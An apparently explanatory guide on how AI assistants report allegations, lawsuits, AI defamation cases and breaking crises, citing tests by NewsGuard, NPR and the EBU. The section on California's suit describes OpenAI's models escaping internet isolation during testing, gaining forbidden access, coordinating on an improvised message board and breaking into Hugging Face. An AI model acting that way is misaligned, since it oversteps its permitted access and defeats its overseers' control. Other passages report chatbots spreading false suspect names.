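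Official wording can blur the line between civil and criminal cases. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, often announces that it has "charged" someone when it has filed a civil suit. Many readers will think of a prosecution if an assistant repeats "charged", so "sued" is better.

### What a decision proves

Prosecutors in most English-speaking countries must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Courts don't work in percentages, but suppose the evidence made it 80 per cent likely that Reed started a fire. A criminal jury should acquit him, even though a civil jury should find him liable.

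This is why both verdicts on O. J. Simpson can stand. A criminal jury acquitted him of two murders in 1995, and a civil jury found him liable for the deaths in 1997. An assistant should report both verdicts. The acquittal doesn't establish that he didn't do it or that he got away with it.

Packer described the presumption of innocence as a direction to officials about how to treat a suspect, which they must follow even if they expect a conviction. It doesn't establish that the suspect is innocent or require a reader to believe that the suspect probably is.

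Settlements often leave the main accusation undecided. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes the SEC's suit against Sergii Grybniak over a sale of crypto tokens. A court found that Grybniak had failed to register the sale, but it left the fraud allegations for trial because the facts were in dispute. Grybniak then settled without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations and paid a $100,000 penalty, so no court ever decided whether he had committed fraud.

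A dismissal may show only that the complaint was inadequate. A federal judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI because xAI had failed to plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. An assistant can accurately say that the judge dismissed the suit, but not that the judge found OpenAI took nothing.

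An appeal can make a page false even if it was accurate when written. An Australian jury convicted Cardinal George Pell of child sexual abuse in December 2018, and an appeal court upheld the verdict in 2019. The High Court quashed the convictions in April 2020. Articles from before that ruling still describe Pell as convicted, so an assistant should search for an appeal before repeating a verdict.

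### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders, repayments and civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant.

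Much of the story isn't in dispute. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, the company acknowledged that its models had escaped their isolation from the internet during security tests and compromised Hugging Face's systems. An assistant can sort the main claims like this:

| Claim | Who accepts or asserts it | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July | Both sides | State it as fact |
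| An alert reached OpenAI on 27 June, and staff let the test continue | OpenAI, in its own report | "OpenAI acknowledges that…" |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | California, which says OpenAI admitted it | "California says OpenAI admitted that…" |
| The attack was foreseeable, and OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | California | "California alleges that…" |
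| OpenAI broke the law | California | "California alleges this, and no court has ruled on it." |

The state's own document makes these distinctions easy to miss. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens by alleging its facts "based on information and belief", which means that the state believes them but doesn't claim first-hand knowledge of them. It then makes flat statements, such as "the attack was entirely foreseeable". Many retrieval systems give a model only extracts from a long document, and an extract from the third page wouldn't show that the sentence was an allegation.

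A complaint is also a poor source for the other side's position. California writes that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published account, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and it notified Hugging Face after connecting the alert to the attack. OpenAI may have told investigators something different, but an assistant should take each side's position from that side's own statements where it can.

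News reports can also drop qualifiers. OpenAI wrote that the events did not affect "OpenAI customer data". Xinhua left out the word "OpenAI" and reported the company as saying that the incident did not affect customer data. Xinhua's next paragraph reported Hugging Face's statement that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. An assistant that quoted only the shortened version would have given the false impression that no customer data was affected.

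An assistant also shouldn't add "OpenAI denies the allegations" out of habit. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This complaint about fairness doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people.

Foreseeability is probably the hardest claim to describe, because OpenAI's admissions support it but don't settle it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) attributes the account of the decision after the 27 June alert to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI also acknowledges that an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access in late May, but says the leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't know how significant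 this was.

Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Their analysis therefore can't confirm or refute OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings, which matter most to California's case.

### When the assistant's maker is a party

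Many people will ask ChatGPT, OpenAI's own assistant, about this suit. Its rivals' assistants aren't neutral either, since Anthropic, Google and xAI could all benefit if the suit embarrasses OpenAI. An assistant can be biased without being instructed to be, because its developer chooses the example answers and ratings that shape it, and staff may see a gentle answer about their employer as fair.

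The assistant should name the connection and then answer as it would about any other company. In the week after the filing, ChatGPT could have answered "Did OpenAI break the law?" like this:

"No court has decided that. OpenAI, which made me, acknowledges that its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July during testing. California alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI has admitted that staff looked into an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, which gives some support to the claim that the attack was foreseeable. The company says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified."

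If an assistant discloses that its maker is a party to the case, users know to be careful, but the disclosure doesn't remove any bias. The assistant could also overcorrect and treat its maker more harshly than the evidence warrants. A simple way to check for either problem is to swap the parties' names, keep the facts the same, and see whether the wording of the answer changes. Evaluators can also ask Grok and ChatGPT about xAI's suit against OpenAI, where their makers are on opposite sides, and compare both answers with the judge's ruling.

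OpenAI's admission about 27 June deserves more trust than its assurance that its customers' data were safe, because the admission goes against the company's interest.

### When a false accusation becomes a lawsuit

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. The statement has to reach someone other than its subject, but one reader can be enough. In the United States, public figures who sue must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

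Accurately attributing an accusation usually reduces legal risk. US law generally protects fair and accurate reports of official proceedings, but not reports that turn an allegation into a finding. Grybniak has sued Google and X, alleging that their AI products did this by saying a federal court had ruled that he committed securities fraud. The Volokh Conspiracy judged that Grok's "according to the SEC" seemed true, but that its reference to a court ruling seemed wrong. By its count, these were the eighth and ninth US lawsuits over allegedly defamatory AI output, so courts have had few chances to settle the law.

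| Case | Accusation in the AI output | Outcome or latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Embezzlement | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Taking part in the US Capitol riot | Settlement, August 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | A state lawsuit over deceptive sales | Return to Minnesota state court, January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Google | Sexual assault, a criminal record and more | Judge refused to dismiss, July 2026 |

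Mark Walters, a radio host, had unusually weak facts for his defamation suit against OpenAI. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and it invented an embezzlement claim against Walters. Riehl had seen warnings about errors and worked out within about 90 minutes that the claim was false, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog. ABA Journal reports that he never published it. Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, Walters hadn't shown fault by OpenAI, and he hadn't shown recoverable damages.

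Wolf River Electric, a solar company, can point to former customers who apparently believed the output. They said they had cancelled after Google search results stated that the company had settled a lawsuit with Minnesota's attorney general, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The government had never sued the company. The law firm Quinn Emanuel puts the damages claim at more than $100 million. A federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had moved it too late, so that ruling did not address the merits.

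The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025. They settled that August without a court ruling on his claim, and under the settlement he became an adviser to the company on political bias. His separate suit against Google lists 22 statements by its AI products, including that he had been convicted of assault.

In July 2026, Judge Adams let the suit *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* go ahead (Adams, 2026). At this stage, Delaware allows a claim to proceed if it could possibly succeed, even if success isn't probable. Adams therefore accepted for the moment Starbuck's allegation that Google's AI had admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 people, although an AI product's account of its own history is weak evidence. The judge also warned that the opinion would not always use words like "alleged" and that it conveyed "no agreement with the truth" of the claims. An assistant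 that summarised a page from the middle could easily report Starbuck's version as the court's finding. Claims Journal's headline, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), describes the ruling accurately.

Starbuck says he had warned Google's lawyers before the 22 statements appeared. Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known in advance that the output would probably be false. If courts accept warnings like Starbuck's as proof of knowledge, developers will have a strong reason to act on complaints quickly.

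A regional court in Munich was less willing to rely on the reader's caution. On 28 May 2026, it held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Google had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the judges rejected this argument because the summary was a self-contained statement. Google said it would appeal, so the ruling isn't final.

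### European complaints about invented crimes

People can also complain under European data-protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate and doesn't require proof of lost income or malice. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely said he was convicted of murdering two of his sons, in an answer that also included his real home town and the correct number of children. According to noyb, ChatGPT stopped giving this answer once it began searching the web for information about people, but the false data might still be in the model.

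In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot falsely accused a German journalist, Martin Bernklau, of crimes including child abuse. Bernklau had spent years reporting on trials, and Copilot probably made the error because his name often appeared beside descriptions of other people's crimes. He too took the matter to a data-protection authority.

Blocking a name altogether prevents such errors, but it also blocks every accurate answer that includes the name. Ars Technica reported in December 2024 that ChatGPT broke off whenever it had to write "Brian Hood". Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT described him as guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. The block also stopped ChatGPT from telling anyone that Hood was the whistleblower.

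### What newsrooms and Wikipedia do

The Associated Press stylebook tells journalists to name the source of an allegation, such as an indictment or an official, and not to use "alleged" as a routine qualifier. It also warns against using the word for an event that everyone agrees happened, when the dispute is about who took part.

State officials broke these rules in opposite ways when they wrote about the Hugging Face break-in. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* used "allegedly" for the break-in, which OpenAI had admitted. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced an investigation into OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight", which treated the question under investigation as already answered. An assistant that copied either press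 release's wording would have repeated its error.

Wikipedia is stricter about private people. Under its policy on living people, editors should seriously consider leaving out any suggestion that someone who isn't a public figure has committed or been accused of a crime, unless a court has convicted them. When courts reach seemingly contradictory results and neither overrules the other, as with Simpson, editors should explain both.

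This suits assistants because they can make an obscure accusation much easier to find. If a user asks what a neighbour is like, the answer probably shouldn't include an arrest that a local paper reported ten years ago. If the user asks about the arrest itself, the assistant can report it, but should look for the outcome and say so if it finds none.

English law restricts even accurate reporting. Under the Contempt of Court Act 1981, a criminal case usually becomes active when someone is arrested. From then on, a publisher can be in contempt for creating a substantial risk of serious prejudice to the trial, even if it didn't intend to. In 2011 the High Court fined the Daily Mirror £50,000 and The Sun £18,000 for their coverage of Christopher Jefferies, whom police had arrested over a murder in Bristol. Jefferies was innocent, and a jury later convicted another man. Australia has similar rules,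 but the US Constitution leaves far less room for them.

The Contempt of Court Act 1981 covers communications addressed to the public or a section of it. It is unclear whether an assistant's private answer counts, but an assistant that gives thousands of people in England the same answer has much the same effect as a newspaper. Jurors there commit an offence if they research their own case, so an assistant should refuse to help with that research if a user mentions being on the jury.

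### Tests on court cases

There is very little evidence on how well assistants follow these rules. No published study appears to have tracked live cases from charge to appeal to check whether assistants keep "alleged" and whether their answers reflect a higher court's reversal of a verdict. Suzgun and colleagues found that assistants rarely dropped qualifiers, but few of the study's news questions depended on one.

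For a study published in February 2025, the BBC asked four AI assistants 100 questions about the news, including whether the nurse Lucy Letby was innocent. Google's Gemini replied that it was up to each individual to decide, and left out that a jury had convicted her of murdering seven babies. Experts had publicly challenged the convictions, so mentioning doubts would have been reasonable, but only after stating the verdicts. A single answer from an old model can't show how common this mistake is.

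The closest evidence on reversals comes from research tools for lawyers. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false or misleadingly sourced answers to about 17 to 33 per cent of queries. One answer presented a US Supreme Court standard on abortion as current law, although the court had overruled it in 2022. The questions concerned settled law, and the tools are now old, but the results show that access to a legal database doesn't guarantee that a system's answers will reflect a later decision that has replaced an earlier one.

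### Does "allegedly" hide strong evidence?

Constant qualifiers can make a well-documented event sound doubtful. In May 2020, a bystander filmed Derek Chauvin, a Minneapolis police officer, kneeling on George Floyd's neck for about nine minutes. Writing that Chauvin "allegedly knelt" would have cast doubt on something millions of people had watched, and would have favoured the defendant while appearing neutral.

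An assistant can describe evidence without announcing a verdict. Before Derek Chauvin's trial for the murder of George Floyd, it could have said: "Video shows Chauvin kneeling on Floyd's neck for about nine minutes. Prosecutors have charged him with murder. His lawyers say that drugs and heart disease caused the death." The video established the act, but the jury still had to decide what caused the death and whether the force was lawful. It convicted Chauvin of murder in April 2021.

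The approach works less well when the public evidence is one-sided. Before a trial, most of it comes from police and prosecutors, and the defence may have said nothing yet. A list of incriminating details can then convince readers that someone is guilty, even if every sentence has a source. The coverage of Jefferies consisted largely of such details. If a user asks "So did he do it?", an assistant should say how strong the known evidence is, who supplied it and whether the defence has answered. Where a jury trial is pending in England, it should leave out a defendant's previous convictions, however relevant they seem, because the judge may have decided that the jury shouldn't hear about them.

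## How should an assistant answer during a breaking crisis?

People ask who carried out a shooting or how many died in an earthquake before any official has begun to find out. In the first hour, officials may have said only that police are at the scene, and much of what an assistant can find online is guesswork or copied from someone else's guesswork.

### Why first reports fail

Few people see a sudden event clearly, and those who do are usually trying to get away from it. Reporters arrive later and must rely on these witnesses' accounts. Many of the resulting mistakes are small and innocent. After two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025, early reports said that the bystander who disarmed one of them owned a fruit shop. He owned a convenience store, according to AAP FactCheck's *Fake quotes fuel Bondi Beach attack disinformation*.

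Mistakes also spread when news outlets and chatbots repeat them. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, social media users posted a flight-tracking screenshot that seemed to show a Chinese cargo plane secretly flying to Iran. The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au repeated the story. In *AI False Claims Monitor*, Talbot and Olson (2025) established from flight records that the flights belonged to Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline, and that none had entered Iranian airspace. Six days after the claim first appeared, their employer, NewsGuard, which rates news sites and tracks false claims, asked 11 chatbots whether the flight data supported it, and six repeated the claim as fact.

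Perplexity's account on X posted that "multiple credible reports" confirmed the landing. But if two newspapers rely on the same misread screenshot, they count as one report. An assistant can't telephone an airline, as Talbot and Olson point out, but it can check where each report got its information. It can also look for a statement from the company involved, such as the denial Cargolux posted on its website.

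Old footage causes trouble because a real video of a fire looks convincing wherever someone says it was filmed. Of the 39 chatbot errors that Full Fact listed in its 2026 trial, 32 involved pictures or video. Grok said a clip of a fire beside Glasgow's main railway station showed the result of Iranian missiles hitting Tel Aviv. ChatGPT matched the same clip to a fire on a named street in Tel Aviv on 26 October 2024, which was just as wrong, but the street and date made it sound verified. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake and dismissed genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

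OpenAI objected that Full Fact had given the chatbots links to social media posts instead of the image and video files. That could explain the error, but a model that couldn't open the clip should have said, "I can't view this video, so I can't tell you where it was filmed."

Sometimes a search finds nothing useful because no reliable source has published anything yet. An assistant may then treat the lack of reports as a denial, as happened with Maduro's capture. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, gives a plainer example in its *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't.

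### How false claims fill the gap

A gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a US conservative activist, at a Utah university on 10 September 2025. Late the next afternoon the authorities still hadn't named a suspect, and social media users and television commentators were spreading false information, according to Abels, Tuquero and Briceño (2025), in *Fact-checking false claims about shooter's identity in Charlie Kirk shooting*. An account posing as a local Fox television station posted the name and photograph of a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto. Grok repeated the accusation to X users, Futurism reported. Grok also credited the identification to CNN and the New York Times, according to eNCA's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*.

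CBS News found 10 posts in which Grok named the wrong suspect. Google's AI Overview told at least one searcher that the last person to ask Kirk a question was the person the FBI was looking for. Grok also said in a dozen posts on the day after the shooting that Kirk was alive, and it called reports of his death "conflicting" after officials had confirmed it.

Even official channels were not fully reliable. Grok produced "enhanced" versions of photographs that the FBI had released. A Utah sheriff's office reposted one of them and only later warned that AI seemed to have altered it, so anyone searching in between could have found the altered image on a police account.

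Throughout 11 September, the correct answer to "Who shot Charlie Kirk?" was "The police haven't named a suspect." An assistant shouldn't name a private person as a suspect until the police or prosecutors have done so. Users lose very little by waiting a few hours for the name, whereas people had already called the man in Toronto a murderer in thousands of posts.

The false claim about Bondi Beach came from a website registered on the day of the attack. The site published an invented interview with "Edward Crabtree", an IT professional who had supposedly disarmed the gunman. Officials named the real man as Ahmed al Ahmed, according to Full Fact's *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online*. Information Age reported that Grok answered correctly when an X user asked for the hero's real name. After another user gave it the text of the fake article, Grok switched to Crabtree and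 added that the prime minister had visited him. It later brought up Crabtree with someone asking about writing a children's book.

The fake article was fairly easy to catch. *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* (Atkinson, 2025) notes that the article put the attack at 2.47 p.m. on Saturday, while the police gave 6.40 p.m. on Sunday. Checking the time against the police statement would have taken one search. All the site's other news stories also led to a single page about carbon targets. An assistant should treat text that a user pastes into a conversation as another unverified source, even if it looks like a news report.

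Grok described the genuine video of al Ahmed as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree, according to AAP FactCheck's *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack*. Grok dominates these stories partly because it replies in public on X, where reporters can count its mistakes. Errors in private conversations with other assistants rarely become public, so we can't tell from these cases which assistant is worst.

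### NewsGuard's tests

NewsGuard tries to measure such failures systematically. In each round, it tests every chatbot on ten false claims spreading online and presents each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. In June 2025, Talbot and Olson found that of 330 responses from 11 chatbots, 94 (28 per cent) repeated the false claim, 198 corrected it, and 38 did neither.

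Two months later the rate reached 35 per cent, up from 18 per cent in August 2024, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Over the same year the share of non-responses fell from 31 per cent to zero, because developers had given chatbots web access and made them answer more questions. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that these changes made the chatbots more useful for some prompts but also more likely to amplify falsehoods.

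| Round | Repeated the claim | Did not answer | Corrected the claim | False share of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The corrected shares for the two August rounds are 100% minus the other two columns. Chatbots became more likely both to correct a falsehood and to repeat one. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose by about a third, which is bad but less than a doubling.

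NewsGuard counts a non-response as a failure, so it reported a "fail rate" of 40 per cent for June. Counting this way makes sense for its questions, since somebody had already disproved every claim, but it wouldn't for questions that nobody can answer yet.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that the rate was "more than 28%" in January 2026. NewsGuard tested the same 11 products again in May, but releases the results only to people who fill in a form. The January rate is close to the June 2025 rate, but small changes between rounds mean little. Each claim accounts for 33 of the 330 responses, so one especially persuasive falsehood can raise the rate by up to 10 percentage points.

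These figures don't measure how often chatbots are wrong in everyday use. The prompts come from a catalogue of provably false claims, and a third are written in the voice of a propagandist. The risk of a wrong answer could be higher or lower for someone who asks which roads are closed after an earthquake.

### A kinder result in 2026

In August 2026 the US public broadcaster NPR published *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, about a test it had run with NewsGuard. NPR said the chatbots did "surprisingly well". The researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. In mid-July they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude the 30 questions, all with web access.

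On average, the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots rejected the premise. The researchers also asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, and ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

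The AI summaries above search results did worse, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed more often than they succeeded. NPR also examined ordinary search results and counted a search as a failure only when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines on a comparable measure that left out partly correct answers.

NPR's July result is closer to NewsGuard's than the headlines suggest. The chatbots failed to debunk about a quarter of the claims in NPR's test, compared with a little over 28 per cent in NewsGuard's January test. NPR's test should have produced better results, because it left out the propagandist's prompts and covered only the six most popular products. Some of the stories were also months old, so fact-checkers had had time to publish corrections.

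That last difference matters most in a crisis. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about finding that AI tools make more errors when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones, which is often the situation in the first hours after an attack. The good result is therefore a stronger reason to trust a chatbot about propaganda from last month than about an explosion that happened today.

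NPR's scoring rule is also useful guidance for writing answers during a crisis, because many readers will stop reading early. To count as a debunk, a response had to get the point right at the start and reach the correct conclusion. Meta AI failed a question about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally. It attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

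### The EBU and BBC study

The results were different for ordinary news questions. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by the EBU and the BBC, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. Working in 14 languages, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries gave the assistants 30 questions of the kind their audiences had asked. The broadcasters' journalists judged 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent.

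The 45 per cent figure counts sourcing problems as well as inaccuracies, though people often quote it as if that share of the answers were false. Sourcing problems, such as a link that didn't support the claim beside it, were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers overall and 72 per cent of Gemini's. Significant accuracy problems affected 20 per cent of answers, ranging only from 18 to 22 per cent across the four assistants.

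The assistants struggled particularly with fast-moving stories. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant issues in 47 per cent of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake had struck on 28 March, two months before the test, so the death toll was no longer changing by the hour. But the early totals were still online, and the Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often combine articles published at different times. Outdated figures from a crisis can therefore cause errors long after the event.

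The journalists also complained about tone. One BBC evaluator wrote that Gemini had given an explanation instead of a simple "we don't know". Of the 3,113 questions, including extra ones that individual broadcasters added, the assistants declined to answer only 17.

The study has weaknesses. Broadcasters are in dispute with AI companies over the use of their work, so the journalists who judged the answers had a stake in the results. Each prompt also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible, which probably produced some sourcing errors that ordinary users wouldn't see. The assistants were also already improving. On the BBC's questions alone, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 per cent in December 2024 to 37 per cent about six months later.

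The EBU (2025) said it wanted to continue the monitoring, but no later round seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the October 2025 figures in July 2026. By then, 10 per cent of respondents in a Reuters Institute survey cited in the article were using chatbots for news, up from 7 per cent a year earlier.

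All three tests used questions about recent and sometimes contested facts, but the questions had answers by the time the researchers asked them. Nobody appears to have tested assistants systematically on the first hour of a crisis, when the right reply is often that nobody knows.

### Instructions and explanations

Officials at the scene of a crisis give instructions and make claims about what happened. An assistant should pass on the instructions immediately and attribute the claims to whoever made them, even when both come in one sentence. If an official says, "Leave the port area, because terrorists have attacked it," the assistant should tell people to leave the area and say that the official attributed the attack to terrorists.

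The difference lies in the cost of being wrong. Suppose that leaving home unnecessarily costs someone *C*, that staying when the danger is real costs *L*, and that *p* is the chance that the danger is real. Leaving is the better choice whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or:

*p* > *C*/*L*

If being caught in a fire is 1,000 times as bad as wasting an evening on a needless evacuation, people should leave even if the chance of danger is only 1 in 500. Very few official evacuation orders are that unreliable, so an assistant has no reason to wait for a second source before passing one on.

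The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 showed both kinds of error, a false alarm and a late warning. On 9 January officials accidentally sent an evacuation warning meant for one area to nearly 10 million people across the county. The warning frightened many of them, and a correction soon followed. Two nights earlier, residents of western Altadena, where nearly all of the Eaton fire's deaths occurred, received their first evacuation order about nine hours after the fire started.

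False alarms do lasting harm, because people who have fled for nothing may ignore the next evacuation order. An assistant can limit this harm by taking the order from the issuing body's alert and giving the time and exact area. Fake accounts can invent evacuation orders as easily as they can invent suspects. If the assistant can find an order only in a social media post, it should say so and point the user to the emergency service's alerts, but it shouldn't say there is no danger.

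Hedging an evacuation order is dangerous. "The fire service has ordered everyone east of Mill Road to leave. Go now" is much better than "Officials have reportedly suggested that some residents may wish to leave."

The calculation favours leaving, but it doesn't apply to every instruction. During London's Grenfell Tower fire in June 2017, the fire brigade kept telling residents to stay in their flats until 2.47 a.m., almost two hours after the fire began. Seventy-two people died, and a public inquiry concluded that an earlier evacuation would have saved lives. If officials say "stay inside" and a user reports smoke coming under the door, the assistant should tell them to call the emergency number at once and report it. It should also say that the general advice may not fit their situation, because the officials who wrote it didn't know about the smoke.

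Explanations of a crisis can nearly always wait. Learning an hour sooner who caused an explosion seldom protects anyone, and a wrong answer can lead a crowd to attack an innocent person. But the assistant should not delay information that people need to stay safe. If the police release a description of an armed man and warn people not to approach him, the assistant should pass on the description and tell people to stay away from him, while still calling him a suspect.

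An assistant should attribute official explanations even when nobody has yet contradicted them. In the EBU toolkit's example, Copilot presented the White House's account of how it had calculated its tariffs as fact, although several economists had refuted it. In a crisis, officials may be explaining their own side's conduct, and any evidence against their explanation may take days to appear.

On 23 March 2025 Israeli troops killed 15 medics and rescue workers near Rafah, in southern Gaza. The Israeli army said its soldiers had fired on vehicles approaching suspiciously without headlights or emergency signals. In early April the New York Times published a video from the phone of one of the dead medics, after verifying where and when the medic had filmed it. The video showed marked ambulances and a fire engine with their headlights and emergency lights on. The army then acknowledged its first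 account was mistaken.

Before the video appeared, a good answer would have been "The Israeli army says the vehicles had no lights on. No independent evidence has confirmed this." Afterwards, an assistant should have stated as fact that the lights were on, and mentioned the army's earlier claim only to explain the change. The army also said, without publishing evidence, that some of the dead belonged to Hamas, which footage of headlights couldn't confirm or refute. Once someone has checked a video's date and place, an assistant should give it more weight than an interested party's word about the events it shows, but shouldn't use it to decide what happened off camera.

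### One hour, one day and one month

Suppose that a warehouse explodes in the imaginary town of Port Ellery at 6 p.m. on Monday 9 March. An hour later, someone asks an assistant what happened. A good answer would be:

"As of 7 p.m., the fire service has ordered everyone within two kilometres of the port to leave by the north road, because the smoke may be toxic. If you're in that area, you should leave now. A warehouse exploded at about 6 p.m., and the city hospital says it is treating 11 people. Officials haven't given a death toll. The interior minister has called the explosion an attack but hasn't offered evidence, and the police say they don't know the cause. They plan to give an update at 8 p.m., which may change this answer."

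The answer puts the order first because some readers will need nothing else. The count of 11 patients comes from one hospital, so the answer doesn't present it as the total number of injured. It also doesn't name a dock worker whom people on social media are accusing. If the user asks about the worker, the assistant can reply that the police haven't named any suspect.

A day later, much more is known:

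"As of 6 p.m. on Tuesday, the regional health office says the explosion killed at least 14 people. Six others are missing, so the toll may rise. The evacuation order now covers only the streets within 500 metres of the port. Nobody has established the cause. The interior minister still calls the explosion an attack, but harbour camera footage, which two news agencies have checked, shows smoke coming from the roof for 20 minutes beforehand. That suggests a fire set off the explosion, though the footage doesn't show how the fire began. Investigators expect to enter the building on Thursday, and their findings could settle whether it was an accident."

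Here the assistant weighs the minister's statement against the video and says how much the video establishes. An arsonist could also have caused the smoke, so "the video proves it was an accident" would be as premature as the minister's claim. The assistant should include the time stamp for the smaller evacuation zone, because a user could act on yesterday's boundary or see it in a friend's screenshot.

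After a month, the answer can begin with the cause:

"Sparks from welding started a fire that set off fertiliser in the warehouse, according to the investigators' interim report. The explosion on 9 March killed 19 people. The investigators found no trace of a bomb, and the interior minister has withdrawn the claim that it was an attack. As of 9 April, prosecutors are deciding whether to charge the warehouse's owner. The final report is due in September and could still change the account of how the fire spread."

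The answer no longer needs "at least" before the death toll, because officials have accounted for everyone who was missing. It still briefly mentions the minister's claim, because many people heard it in the first hour and never heard the withdrawal. If a user returns to the conversation where the assistant first answered, the assistant should search again and correct that answer openly: "When you asked on 9 March, I told you the minister had called this an attack. The minister has since withdrawn that."

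## How do readers respond to hedges and refusals?

The suggested answers about Port Ellery only work if readers take a hedge the way the assistant means it. On the Tuesday evening after the explosion, the health office had confirmed 14 deaths and six people were missing. A user who asked how many people had died could have received any of these answers:

| Form | Answer | What it tells the reader | What it costs |
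|---|---|---|---|
| Flat assertion | "The explosion killed 14 people." | A figure that is easy to remember | It is probably too low, and the reader has no reason to check again |
| Vague hedge | "Reports suggest around 14 deaths, but the situation is still developing." | The figure may change | The reader can't tell whether it could rise by one or by a hundred |
| Specific statement of what is unknown | "Officials have confirmed 14 deaths, and six people are missing." | Why the figure may change, and roughly how far | The assistant has to find the detail, and the reader has to work out what it implies |
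| Numerical estimate | "The explosion killed between 14 and 20 people." | The size of the doubt | The upper limit is only as good as the list of missing people |
| Refusal with a link | "I can't give casualty figures. Please see the health office's website." | Where to look | The reader still has no answer, and the website may be out of date |

The final toll was 19, so the range would have included it and the flat assertion would have been five too low. No single experiment appears to have compared all five forms, but researchers have tested most of them separately.

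### Ranges and vague caveats

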